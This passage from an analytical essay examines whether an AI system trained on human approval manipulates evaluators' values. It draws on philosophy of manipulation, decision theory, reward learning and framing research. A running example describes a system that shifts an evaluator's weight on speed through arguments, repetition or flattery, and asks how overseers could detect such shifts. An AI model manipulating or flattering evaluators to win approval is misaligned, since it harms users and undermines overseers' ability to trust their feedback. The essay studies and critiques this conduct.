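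Noggle chooses the influencer's view. He doubts that anyone can formulate objective standards of relevance. He also wants manipulation to parallel lying, where a person who sincerely asserts something false isn't lying. He thinks a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it, which they can if the test is their own intention. He therefore accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator. The racist is still open to severe moral criticism, and may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to hold racist views.

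Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer objective standards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Noggle's choice also creates a problem for AI, because a system trained to win approval may have no sincere view of what the evaluator ought to care about. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives an example in which an algorithm shows frightened viewers videos about insurrection, and some may go on to buy guns. The engineer expected the algorithm only to match people with videos and advertisements that already interested them. The viewers seem to have been manipulated, though no person meant to lead them astray.

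The indifference view doesn't require such an intention. According to Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, manipulators choose a means of influence for some reason other than to reveal reasons to their target, typically because it works best. This describes a system trained on approval quite well. If training favored stories about slow software because they raised ratings, a wish to inform the evaluator doesn't explain why the system tells them. The view is demanding, though, because even giving the evaluator an excellent argument would be manipulation if training had selected the argument only for its effect.

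### Shifts that nobody notices

A change in values may be objectionable even without manipulation. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss professionals who use AI to help make decisions. They treat autonomy as a combination of competence and authenticity, where authenticity means that a person's motives and values are their own. A hiring manager committed to fairness might act inauthentically by relying on a biased résumé filter, because her decision conflicts with values she still holds. Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned with what happens if months of using such a filter change how much she cares about fairness.

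They propose that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Someone who can't detect a change can't judge whether it fits their "practical identity", meaning the central commitments that shape how they see the world and act. They cite experiments in which people took on an AI system's slant without noticing, and argue that many small shifts could add up to values that conflict with a person's core commitments. They consider this worse than losing a skill. A person may recover a skill once they stop using the system, but a change in values is harder to notice, and the new values may lead the person to resist any attempt to restore the old ones.

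They see a particular danger for people outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Language models tend to reflect American values, so users elsewhere are more likely to absorb values that don't fit their own identities.

In a 2025 commentary, Aboodi objected to this argument that inauthentic shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but aren't a separate problem. Aboodi also argued that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is itself peculiar to WEIRD cultures, which undercuts the claim to be protecting people outside those cultures. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026) that becoming alienated from one's identity is a problem in its own right, and that designers of AI systems need to account for it. They also cited further evidence that language models align with US cultural values.

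Aboodi's first criticism gains some support from the original article, which calls these shifts a "type of manipulation" and warns that they are an effective way to change behavior. If they are manipulation, it is unclear what authenticity adds. Whether it adds anything depends on how broadly one defines manipulation. By Noggle's definition, a shift that nobody intended isn't manipulation, so a hiring manager could come to value fairness less without anyone having manipulated her. On the indifference view, many of the same shifts would count as manipulation, which makes Aboodi's position easier to defend.

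But even the indifference view doesn't cover everything. Suppose a system gives the hiring manager honest advice, chosen only to inform her, and its phrasing happens to make her care less about fairness. This isn't manipulation, but she might be dismayed to find out. Buijsman and colleagues are right that such a change can matter even without manipulation. A developer worried only about manipulation would check the system's incentives and methods, but one worried about alienation would also have to monitor accidental drift in users' values.

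The cultural criticism is harder to assess. Someone whose identity centers on duty to family can regret losing that commitment without valuing individual autonomy, so concern about losing central commitments needn't be Western. The awareness condition is more vulnerable to Aboodi's objection because it makes each person responsible for inspecting and approving their own values. A tradition that leaves this to elders or religious teachers might reject that condition.

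Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", deliberate pauses or obstacles that make users reflect, though they note that its effects need more testing. For the software designs, an overseer could show the evaluator a record of the change from 0.4 to 0.7 and ask whether it fits what they care about most. This would satisfy the awareness condition, but the evaluator would judge the change by the new values, a problem for any test that relies on approval after the change. Buijsman and colleagues also recommend systems that adapt to each user's values. These would put less pressure on users to conform, but if they adapted too closely, they could prevent the legitimate changes that Ammann wants to protect.

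### Three ways to raise the weight on speed

Suppose the AI system corrects the evaluator's mistake about B's privacy and then raises their weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.7. It could raise the weight by arguing, repeating itself or flattering the evaluator. The evaluator chooses A in all three cases, which differ only in how the weight was changed.

If the system argues, it might point out that the evaluator lets shops track their purchases in return for small discounts, and claim that someone who really gave privacy a weight of 0.6 would refuse. The evaluator can see what the system is doing and reply, perhaps that they accept the tracking out of laziness and wish they didn't. If they find the argument convincing after thinking it over, the change is self-determined and they are aware of it.

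That settles whether the evaluator took part in the change, but not whether the argument was any good. Shopping habits might reveal what a person values, or they might reveal weakness of will. An overseer who wants to exclude persuasive but bad arguments has to decide which they reveal, and that requires a view about what counts as a good reason. The overseer should also ask why the system chose this argument. If the system would have argued just as fluently for privacy after producing design B, then the argument is manipulation under the indifference view. Showing the evaluator the best case for both sides would reduce the effect of the system's choice of argument.

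With repetition, the system mentions speed in every paragraph and privacy once, without adding facts or arguments. The evaluator may not notice, but could find out by counting. They can also stop reading, so their position is roughly Finley's. We can't judge the repetition by Noggle's theory until we decide how much attention speed deserves. The repetition resembles the vivid description of starving children if the evaluator had been neglecting speed, but it draws too much attention to speed if 0.4 was already right.

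Repetition can also turn into nagging. An evaluator who approves design A just to stop the messages may still give speed a weight of 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging is a problem for theories like Noggle's early one, because it doesn't obviously produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In his 2025 book, Noggle answers that such pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, which is a different kind of mistake. An overseer can handle this case without judging any change in values, because the evaluator's weights are the same as before and, with accurate beliefs, still favor B.

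Flattery is the clearest case. The system praises the evaluator's insight whenever they mention speed and ignores them when they mention privacy, much as Skinner's students rewarded steps toward the door. On almost any view of good reasons, the pleasure of a compliment is no reason to care more about fast software. Noticing the flattery doesn't make it acceptable. Noggle points out that people can know that someone is playing on their emotions and still be targets of manipulation. So the awareness condition may be necessary for an authentic change, but it can't be sufficient.

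A test based on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Douglas requires less knowledge of the right weights. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarizes his proposal as a right against significant changes to one's mind by processes that are insensitive to the relevant reasons. An overseer could check for insensitivity by swapping "speed" and "privacy" in the explanation. The flattery and the repetition would work just as well after the swap. The argument about shopping habits would make no sense, because a willingness to trade privacy for discounts is no evidence of caring more about privacy. The test can be too strict, since a person who has overlooked privacy may need a repeated reminder. It also can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that is specific to its subject.

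An overseer who rejects the new weight because of how it came about still has to choose another, which might be the starting weight or the no-AI baseline. Most real explanations also mix several kinds of influence. Suppose the argument moved the evaluator from 0.4 to 0.55 and flattery moved them from there to 0.7. If the overseer counts only the change due to the argument, B wins, but attributing just 0.01 more to the argument would reverse the result. The evaluator is unlikely to know how much each influence moved them that precisely.

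## Treating values as beliefs about what matters

An apparent change in an evaluator's values may really be a change in belief. An overseer wouldn't have to choose between the old and new weights if one of them were a mistake, and could apply the accuracy test to the whole reweighting explanation, including the part that raised the weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.7. Economists and philosophers have defended several versions of this idea, which differ over what the beliefs are about.

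### Constant tastes

Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices, income, information or skill when someone's behavior changes. In their model, people ultimately want "commodities" such as prestige or the appreciation of music, which they produce from the goods they buy, their time and their know-how. The cost of producing one more unit of a commodity is its shadow price.

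Stigler and Becker say that someone who listens to good music for years acquires a skill, where most people would say they acquire a taste. Suppose a beginner needs two hours to get as much appreciation as an experienced listener gets in one, and an hour of either person's time is worth 20 dollars. That appreciation costs the beginner 40 dollars' worth of time and the experienced listener 20. The experienced listener consumes more of it because it is cheaper for them, though their tastes haven't changed. On this account, Daniel, who worked at jazz until he loved it, got better at listening.

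They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement leads a consumer to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product yields more of some commodity. If a 100-dollar necklace seemed to provide one unit of prestige and now seems to provide 1.25, the price of a unit of prestige has fallen from 100 dollars to 80. The consumer may buy more jewelry without valuing prestige more than before.

On this account, the evaluator's weights on speed and privacy depend on more basic tastes and on beliefs about how speed and privacy serve them. The evaluator might want speed for calm and privacy for security. If their tastes for calm and security are fixed, the stories about slow software must have changed what they believe speed will do for them. The ratio of speed's weight to privacy's rose from 0.4/0.6 to 0.7/0.3. If their beliefs about privacy stayed the same, they must now think that a point of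 speed brings 3.5 times as much calm as they used to think. An auditor could check this new belief by surveying people who use fast and slow software.

But the auditor would first have to know that the evaluator wants calm. Nobody observes the constant tastes, and after any change in behavior an economist can name some commodity that must have become cheaper. According to an article in Mises Daily, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, Stigler and Becker have made changes in taste impossible by definition. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Some applications do yield predictions, such as that older people will adapt less than younger people to a permanent change in their surroundings because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. But the general claim that some such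 explanation always exists is compatible with any evidence, so it gives an overseer no reason to deny that the evaluator simply cares more about speed now.

Even if the theory is right, an accuracy test would miss some of the influence that worries people. Finley, whose recommender system made them obsessed with jazz, may have developed the same listening skill as Daniel without acquiring any false beliefs.

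### Beliefs that can be true or false

Moral cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, distinguish it from objectivism, the view that such beliefs can be true. An overseer who wants to extend the accuracy test to changes in values needs both views to hold. Caring more about privacy would then express a belief that privacy deserves more concern, and the evaluator could be right or wrong about that.

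The test would also need a correct weight, or at least a range of acceptable ones. Suppose the correct weight on speed is 0.5. The evaluator was off by 0.1 before the explanation and by 0.2 after it, so the explanation made them less accurate, and B is the right choice. If the correct weight is 0.6, the same explanation made them more accurate, and A is the right choice.

The overseer may not need an exact weight. If the correct weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5, then 0.7 is too high and B is the better design throughout that range. But many choices between speed and privacy look more like matters of reasonable taste. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, the extended test permits both the old weight and the new one, so it can't settle the choice between A and B. Bradley and Stefánsson note that claims about value could all be indeterminate, or all false, which would leave the overseer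 no truths to find. If there are truths, the overseer needs a way of finding them that doesn't rely on the AI system's persuasion.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in the 1930s and 1940s that much of ethics concerns attitudes rather than beliefs. His work from this period, including *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends planning an evening may agree about what is playing and what it costs, but one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. Stevenson thought that ethical disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Settling the facts ends such a dispute only if the difference in attitude depended on a difference in belief. On his view, two evaluators who know everything about the designs but give speed weights of 0.4 and 0.7 would have no facts left to argue about.

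Stevenson also described persuasive definitions, which change attitudes but can look like statements of fact. A persuasive definition gives an emotionally charged word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In his example, people admire "culture", meaning wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. Someone then announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping to transfer their admiration to that. An AI system could similarly tell the evaluator that real respect for users means never wasting their time. An evaluator who already prizes respect might then give more weight to speed, and a fact-checker would find no error about either design. A cognitivist can reply that there is a truth about what respect requires and that this definition gets it wrong. But the fact-checker would need a theory of respect as well as the product specifications to catch that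 error.

### Lewis's argument against equating desire with belief

A test of beliefs can work as a test of values only if what people want changes with what they believe is good. In *Desire as Belief*, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) argues that the simplest version of this link is impossible for a rational person. He is defending David Hume's view that only desire moves people to act, while belief shows them how to get what they want. He considers a challenge in which a department is choosing between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. If you vote for Meane because you believe it would be good to appoint him, your belief seems to have moved you against your desires. An opponent of Hume might say that believing something is good is the same as desiring it, or necessarily brings that desire with it.

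Let *p* be the proposition that a software team ships the private design, and let *p*° be the proposition that it would be good if the team did. P measures how strongly a person believes something, and V measures how much they desire it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that, for every proposition *p* and every rational person,

V(*p*) = P(*p*°).

Someone who is 60 percent confident that shipping the private design would be good desires it to degree 0.6. Lewis adds an invariance requirement, that learning *p* is true shouldn't change how desirable *p* is:

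V<sub>p</sub>(*p*) = V(*p*),

where the subscript means "after learning *p*". The thesis should still hold after the person learns *p*, so V<sub>p</sub>(*p*) equals their new confidence in *p*°. By the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs, that new confidence is P(*p*° | *p*), the probability of *p*° given *p*. Putting these steps together gives

P(*p*° | *p*) = P(*p*°).

Whether the team ships the design must therefore be independent of whether shipping it would be good. A person's beliefs may satisfy this condition at first, as in this example:

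| | Shipping it would be good | Shipping it wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| The team ships it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The team doesn't ship it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probability that shipping would be good is 0.6, both overall and given that the team ships. Now a reliable colleague reveals that the team will ship the design, or that shipping it would be good, or both. This eliminates the bottom right-hand cell, and the remaining cells add up to 0.8. The probability that shipping would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, but given that the team ships, it is still 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The thesis now implies that the person's desire will fall from 0.75 to 0.6 if they learn that the team has shipped the design, which violates invariance. So nobody can satisfy the thesis and invariance while always updating by Bayes' rule, except in trivial cases. Lewis kept the rule and rejected the thesis. This short version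 of the argument comes from *Desire as Belief II* (1996), where he called his original proof needlessly complicated.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the colleague's message mixes a fact about the team with a claim about value. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and set the world's probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a purely factual proposition then leaves beliefs about value unchanged, so the thesis and invariance can both hold, and Lewis's argument fails. The argument also fails if facts and values are correlated in someone's mind, because their evaluation of *p* might then reasonably change when they learn *p*, which leaves no good case for invariance.

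Their construction would also give the accuracy test something to check. If an evaluator's beliefs about value are independent of the facts, true stories about people waiting for slow software shouldn't change those beliefs, and the move from 0.4 to 0.7 was an error in reasoning. But then the evaluator could never learn from any fact how much speed matters. Anyone who thinks an evaluator can learn this from a month with slow software has to allow correlations between facts and value, and give up invariance.

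Bradley and Stefánsson argue that invariance was never plausible. Lewis used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, who measured the desirability of a proposition by how welcome the news that it is true would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is barely news, so its desirability is close to neutral. Learning that a proposition is true therefore changes its desirability on this measure.

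They still reject the simple thesis, because it allows only two levels of goodness. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are 95 percent sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob, so by the thesis you desire each rescue to degree 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but for the thesis to allow that, you would have to be 190 percent sure that saving both would be good.

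Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed matching desire to expected goodness instead, so that how strongly someone desires an outcome depends on how good it might be as well as how likely it is to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this is consistent with Bayesian decision theory if the contents of claims about value aren't fixed.

In the example of the two designs, the evaluator's weight on speed can be treated as an expected value. Suppose they think the correct weight is either 0.2 or 0.8. Their original weight of 0.4 means they gave 0.8 a probability of one-third, and their new weight of 0.7 means they now give it five-sixths. The odds in favor of 0.8 have risen tenfold, from one-half to five. By Bayes' rule, that is justified only if they were ten times as likely to hear those stories if 0.8 is correct as they were if 0.2 is. A system that tells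 such stories because they win approval would tell them in either case, so they justify almost no change. An auditor could make this criticism without knowing the correct weight. However, it assumes that the stories work as evidence, and a defender might say that they instead help the evaluator see directly how much waiting matters.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, preserve the link between belief and desire in another way. Lewis's proof assumes that *p*° stands for the same proposition as the person's beliefs change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", what it refers to depends on the speaker's state of mind, and the proof doesn't apply. But this reply doesn't help the accuracy test, because an evaluator who says "speed deserves 0.4" before the explanation and "speed deserves 0.7" after it would be truthfully reporting their attitude both times. Hájek and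 Pettit suggest that people who assume they are basically alike can still treat a difference in approval as a sign that someone's attitude formed badly. To use that sign, the overseer would have to go back to judging how the attitude formed.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result, but suggest that it may apply only to impossibly idealized agents, or that Hume's opponents could adopt causal decision theory. Lewis's result is therefore a good argument against one equation but a weak one against cognitivism, since whether values can be true or false doesn't depend on it.

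### Discovering values or constructing them

The evaluator might say, "I didn't change. I realized how much I hate waiting." That is a claim about the evaluator, and if it is true, the explanation improved their self-knowledge. An overseer could check it against independent evidence, such as whether the evaluator had been paying extra for faster software for years. If they had, 0.4 was a poor record of their values and 0.7 may be a better one.

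This requires the value to have existed before the explanation, but psychologists have found that people form some preferences only when asked about them. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people compared pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 percent chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 percent chance of losing 2 dollars. Both are worth just under 4 dollars on average. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. If they had settled preferences between the bets, they should have put a higher price on the bet they chose.

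The experiment used bets of nearly equal value, which make this effect more likely, so it doesn't show that people construct their deepest commitments on the spot. Someone can firmly oppose surveillance and have no settled view on whether speed deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. If their earlier choices consistently imply a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, a claim to have discovered that it was really 0.7 is probably false. If the implied weight ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 depending on how the question was asked, they had no precise weight to discover. The evaluator's sense of recognition can't show whether they discovered a preference or constructed it, because a newly constructed one could feel just as familiar.

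### A fixed ranking of reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) presents a model in which a person's preferences can change while the ranking behind them stays fixed. The person focuses on only some properties of the options at any time, and these motivating properties form a set M. The fixed ranking, called the "weighing relation", ranks combinations of properties rather than outcomes. The person prefers option *x* to option *y* if the properties in M that *x* has rank above those that *y* has.

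Their example is a person choosing between cakes. The person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When both properties motivate the person, they prefer a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When they are thinking only about sweetness, they prefer the sweet one, even though they know the same facts about the cakes in both cases.

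*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), by the same pair, describes a special case in which each property has a numerical weight. Suppose the evaluator gives "private" a weight of 2 and "fast" a weight of 1. When both properties are motivating, design B wins by 2 to 1. If stories about slow software make the evaluator stop considering privacy, A wins by 1 to 0. The reweighting would then be a change of focus, and the underlying ranking would still favor B.

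Dietrich and List argue that not every change of focus can be described as new information. Bayesian learning rules out possibilities permanently, so it can't easily explain a person who switches back and forth between two preferences as the setting changes. It also doesn't explain why a man fighting alcohol addiction would refuse to enter a bar. He already knows what wine is like, but he expects its attractions to become vivid inside and reverse his preference.

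The model is very flexible, though less so than the claim that tastes never change. It makes predictions once a researcher specifies the ranking and which settings make which properties motivating. Even assuming only that at most three properties can motivate a person at once, it predicts that the person will sort the options into at most eight levels of preference. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the approach a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, the standard method of scoring options feature by feature, with some added flexibility.

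Under this model, an overseer might replace the test of accuracy with a test of completeness, by asking what the evaluator would choose with every relevant property in view. Someone still has to decide which properties are relevant. If the evaluator would also give "usable by blind people" a weight of 2, and only A has that property, A wins by 3 to 2. A persuader can therefore get the choice they want by deciding when to stop adding properties to the list. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from the reasons that ought to, but leave the second kind to ethical theories. They also leave open whether deliberation can change the ranking itself. If persuasion can change it, even a complete list won't give a fixed standard.

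### What each version needs

| Version | What an auditor would check | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tastes | Whether speed brings as much of what the evaluator ultimately wants as they now believe | Ultimate tastes are fixed, and the auditor can identify them without inferring them from the choice in dispute |
| Beliefs about value | Whether the new weight is closer to the correct one | A correct weight or narrow range exists, the overseer can find it, and people's desires follow their beliefs about value |
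| Discovered values | Whether the new weight fits the evaluator's earlier conduct | The value existed before the explanation and was precise enough to decide the case |
| Fixed ranking of reasons | Whether the choice survives with every relevant property in view | Persuasion can't change the ranking, and someone can list the relevant properties |

Checking for discovered values is the most practical of these, since it needs only a record of how the evaluator behaved before. It amounts to the starting-values rule with better evidence of what those values were, so it also risks locking them in. Only a truth about value itself could show that the evaluator's settled priorities were wrong, and such a truth is the hardest to establish.

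The same explanation can count as an improvement under one version and not under another. If the evaluator has always hated waiting, but the correct weight on speed is 0.5, the stories improved their self-knowledge but left them acting on a mistaken value. An overseer would have to decide whether to reward accuracy about what the evaluator values or accuracy about what they should value.

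## Whether belief change and value change can be told apart

Most of these proposals can be applied only if an overseer can, in practice, tell a change in values from a change in beliefs. The starting-values rule holds the evaluator's weights fixed while their beliefs improve, and an influence budget counts changes to what people value against a system, but not corrections of their mistakes. Even someone who treats values as beliefs about what matters would want to know whether an explanation changed the evaluator's mind about the software or about how much speed matters.

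### What a choice reveals

Suppose an evaluator with accurate beliefs and weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on privacy prefers design B, talks to an AI system, and then chooses A. Their weight on speed may have risen above 0.56, or their weights may be unchanged and they now doubt B's privacy. With the old weights, A scores 5.0 and B scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6*x*, where *x* is the privacy score they believe B has, so A wins if *x* is below about 5.7. Smaller changes in both weights and beliefs could also lead them to choose A. For example, at a weight of 0.5 on speed, they choose A if they think B's privacy score is below 7.

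Watching more choices helps if the evaluator doubts only B. Someone who distrusts B's encryption will still pay for privacy in other products, while someone who has come to care mostly about speed won't. But suppose the system convinces the evaluator that every published privacy score is inflated, and that real protection is only two-sevenths of the stated figure. If they keep their old weights, they will score a design at 0.4*s* + 0.6 × (2/7)*p*, where *s* and *p* are its stated speed and privacy. An evaluator who trusts the published scores but has adopted a weight of 0.7 on speed would score it at 0.7*s* + 0.3*p*. The first formula is exactly four-sevenths of the second, so the two evaluators rank all designs in the same order. An observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of choices between designs, even though only the first evaluator has a false belief about every product on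 the market.

### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists know a more general form of this problem. In expected utility theory, a person values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to use this theory to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, an observer can represent that person as maximizing expected utility, apparently with only one possible set of probabilities.

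Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this doesn't reveal what the person believes. The probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility whichever event occurs. Without that assumption, a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10 contribute as much to the total as a probability of 0.25 and a utility of 20. The assumption is often doubtful. In health insurance, for example, a sum of money may be worth more or less to someone when they are ill than when they are well.

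Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether hackers will attack the company that uses the software. Two different accounts of their mind predict the same choice:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of A if there is an attack | 2 | 4 |
| Utility of A if there isn't | 18 | 12 |
| Utility of B if there is an attack | 10 | 20 |
| Utility of B if there isn't | 12 | 8 |
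| Expected utility of A | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility of B | 11 | 11 |

The second account halves the probability of an attack and doubles the utilities if one occurs. The probability of no attack rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the utilities in that case shrink by a third. More generally, changing an event's probability from *p* to *q* leaves the totals the same if the utilities in that event are multiplied by *p*/*q*. The second account therefore satisfies all of Savage's axioms if the first one does, and checking the person's choices for inconsistency cannot show which account is wrong.

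A system that talks vividly about hackers could make an evaluator think attacks are more likely, or make them care more about what happens in an attack. Either change may lead to the same choice between A and B.

An observer can learn more from the evaluator's choices if the evaluator can also affect whether an attack happens. With B installed, an attack lowers their utility by 2 points on the first account and raises it by 12 on the second, so only someone who fits the first account would give something up to prevent one. Baccelli reports a common view among decision theorists that beliefs can be inferred from choices only in such cases. Baccelli disputes this view, arguing that some alternatives to expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem. The debate matters most to researchers who want to infer beliefs from choices alone, since an overseer can also ask people what they think.

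The two accounts are still different. The draft *realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On that view, there is a fact about how likely the evaluator thinks an attack is, even if their choices don't reveal it.

### People who don't pursue their goals well

Those examples assumed that the evaluator is rational, and the problem is worse without that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, skill and bias. An observer sees only the behavior *π*, where *p*(*R*) = *π*, and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

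Even perfect knowledge of an evaluator's behavior, π, isn't enough to identify their reward function. Any reward function is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. An evaluator who chooses A might want speed and be good at getting it, or might want privacy and be terrible at getting it.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of wants and planning method by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that this measure favors some absurd pairs. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as they do anyway. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds. The program for either pair needs only a description of the person's behavior and a few extra lines. Reversing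 a sensible pair, so that the person wants the opposite and always chooses what serves those wants least, also leaves the program's length almost unchanged.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify their biases in numerical detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how much stronger. Their argument here is informal, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture.

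Armstrong and Mindermann also describe an ambiguity between two plausible explanations, neither of which requires an evaluator who plans backward. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, which suggests that he might have the one hand that beats hers. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, even though her belief and desire in one are the opposite of those in the other.

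If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code. One version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were above one-half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behavior and call if they were below one-half. This works only if the reader knows what the program's variables stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention the more practical approach of seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will win, she probably wants the money.

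Even that inference depends on assumptions, called normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonably rational behavior. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone. They agree fairly often about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of them.

For the software evaluator, an overseer might assume that people usually choose what seems best to them, that they answer factual questions honestly, and that their priorities don't change in ten minutes for no reason. The overseer needs the honesty assumption because answering a question is also behavior, and someone who says "B is very private" might believe it or might be trying to please the person asking. All three assumptions are reasonable, but they are more likely than usual to fail during persuasion.

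Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulative advertising. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may be rational and now want the product, or they may want what they always wanted and the advertisement has overridden their judgment. Both explanations fit everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behavior serves their reward function badly. An observer can check for this only after deciding which reward function the person has, so the definition can't help an overseer choose between the old and new weights.

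### What reward learning picks up

Developers face this problem when they train a model to predict human ratings. For practical purposes, Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as the best available learning method's estimate of how the person would currently evaluate events. They acknowledge that this mixes preferences with beliefs, moods, bodily states and biases. If the method is based on the assumption that people know what they are doing, developers might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, that people want clickbait because they click on it, or that people want a chatbot to flatter them because they rate flattering answers highly.

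A change in any of these factors then looks like a change in the reward function. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want an assistant to serve another one, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a new preference. They also find it strange to count a change of belief as one.

Carroll and colleagues see only two ways to find a person's true reward function, if there is one. The first is to correct the person's feedback for every bias and gap in knowledge, which would require an accurate model of those biases. The second is to get feedback from the person in a state free of biases and gaps. One philosopher they cite says that such an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

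### Measuring content and importance

Political scientists who study issue framing have tried to separate the two kinds of change by asking people about each. In issue framing, a speaker or news story emphasizes one aspect of an issue over others. For example, a report on a Ku Klux Klan rally might present it as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order.

The way an issue is framed can affect what someone believes about it (belief content) or how much weight they give a consideration when forming an opinion (belief importance). For example, a report that frames a rally as dangerous may teach one reader that rallies can be dangerous. Another reader may already know this but give it more weight after reading the report.

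In the late 1990s, Thomas Nelson and colleagues argued that framing works mainly by changing how important people think different considerations are. In experiments that test this, people read or watch versions of a news report that differ in emphasis, then state their opinion and rate the importance of various considerations. *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (Slothuus, 2008) reports that Nelson's group and others found support for this view on issues including civil liberties, welfare and doctor-assisted suicide. Nelson and a coauthor preferred to reserve the word "framing" for messages that reinterpret existing information without adding new information. Slothuus objected that this definition settles a question that experiments should answer, because the same news story can affect different readers in different ways.

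Slothuus tested both routes with 408 students at Danish folk high schools, which offer courses without degrees, usually to people between high school and college. The two main groups each read an article about a government bill to cut welfare benefits after six months. One article emphasized that the bill would encourage people to find jobs, and the other that it would make more people poor. Both articles contained the same basic facts and mentioned both arguments. A control group read about international terrorism. Many participants had also given their opinion on benefit cuts five to 14 days earlier.

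| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Job article | Poverty article |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of keeping costs down | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are responsible for their situation | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Support in the control group was 0.44, so each article moved opinion in the expected direction. The articles also affected importance and content. Controlling for these measures reduced the articles' effect on support from 0.19 to 0.11. Slothuus concluded that framing can work by changing either one.

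The route seemed to depend on the reader. The articles worked through both content and importance among people who knew a moderate amount about politics, but only through importance among those who knew the most. They had no clear effect on people who knew the least, or on those with strong views about economic equality. However, these comparisons involved small groups. The estimated effect was 0.10 for people with strong views and 0.20 for those with weak views, but the first estimate came from only 67 people, so a real effect of that size could fail to reach statistical significance.

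A larger experiment, *News framing and public opinion* (2012), tested the same two routes with 1,537 people. It also found effects through both, but the content route was more prominent. Both routes had stronger effects on people who knew more about politics. Slothuus had found no content effect among the most knowledgeable, so it isn't clear how knowledge affects the relative strength of the two routes.

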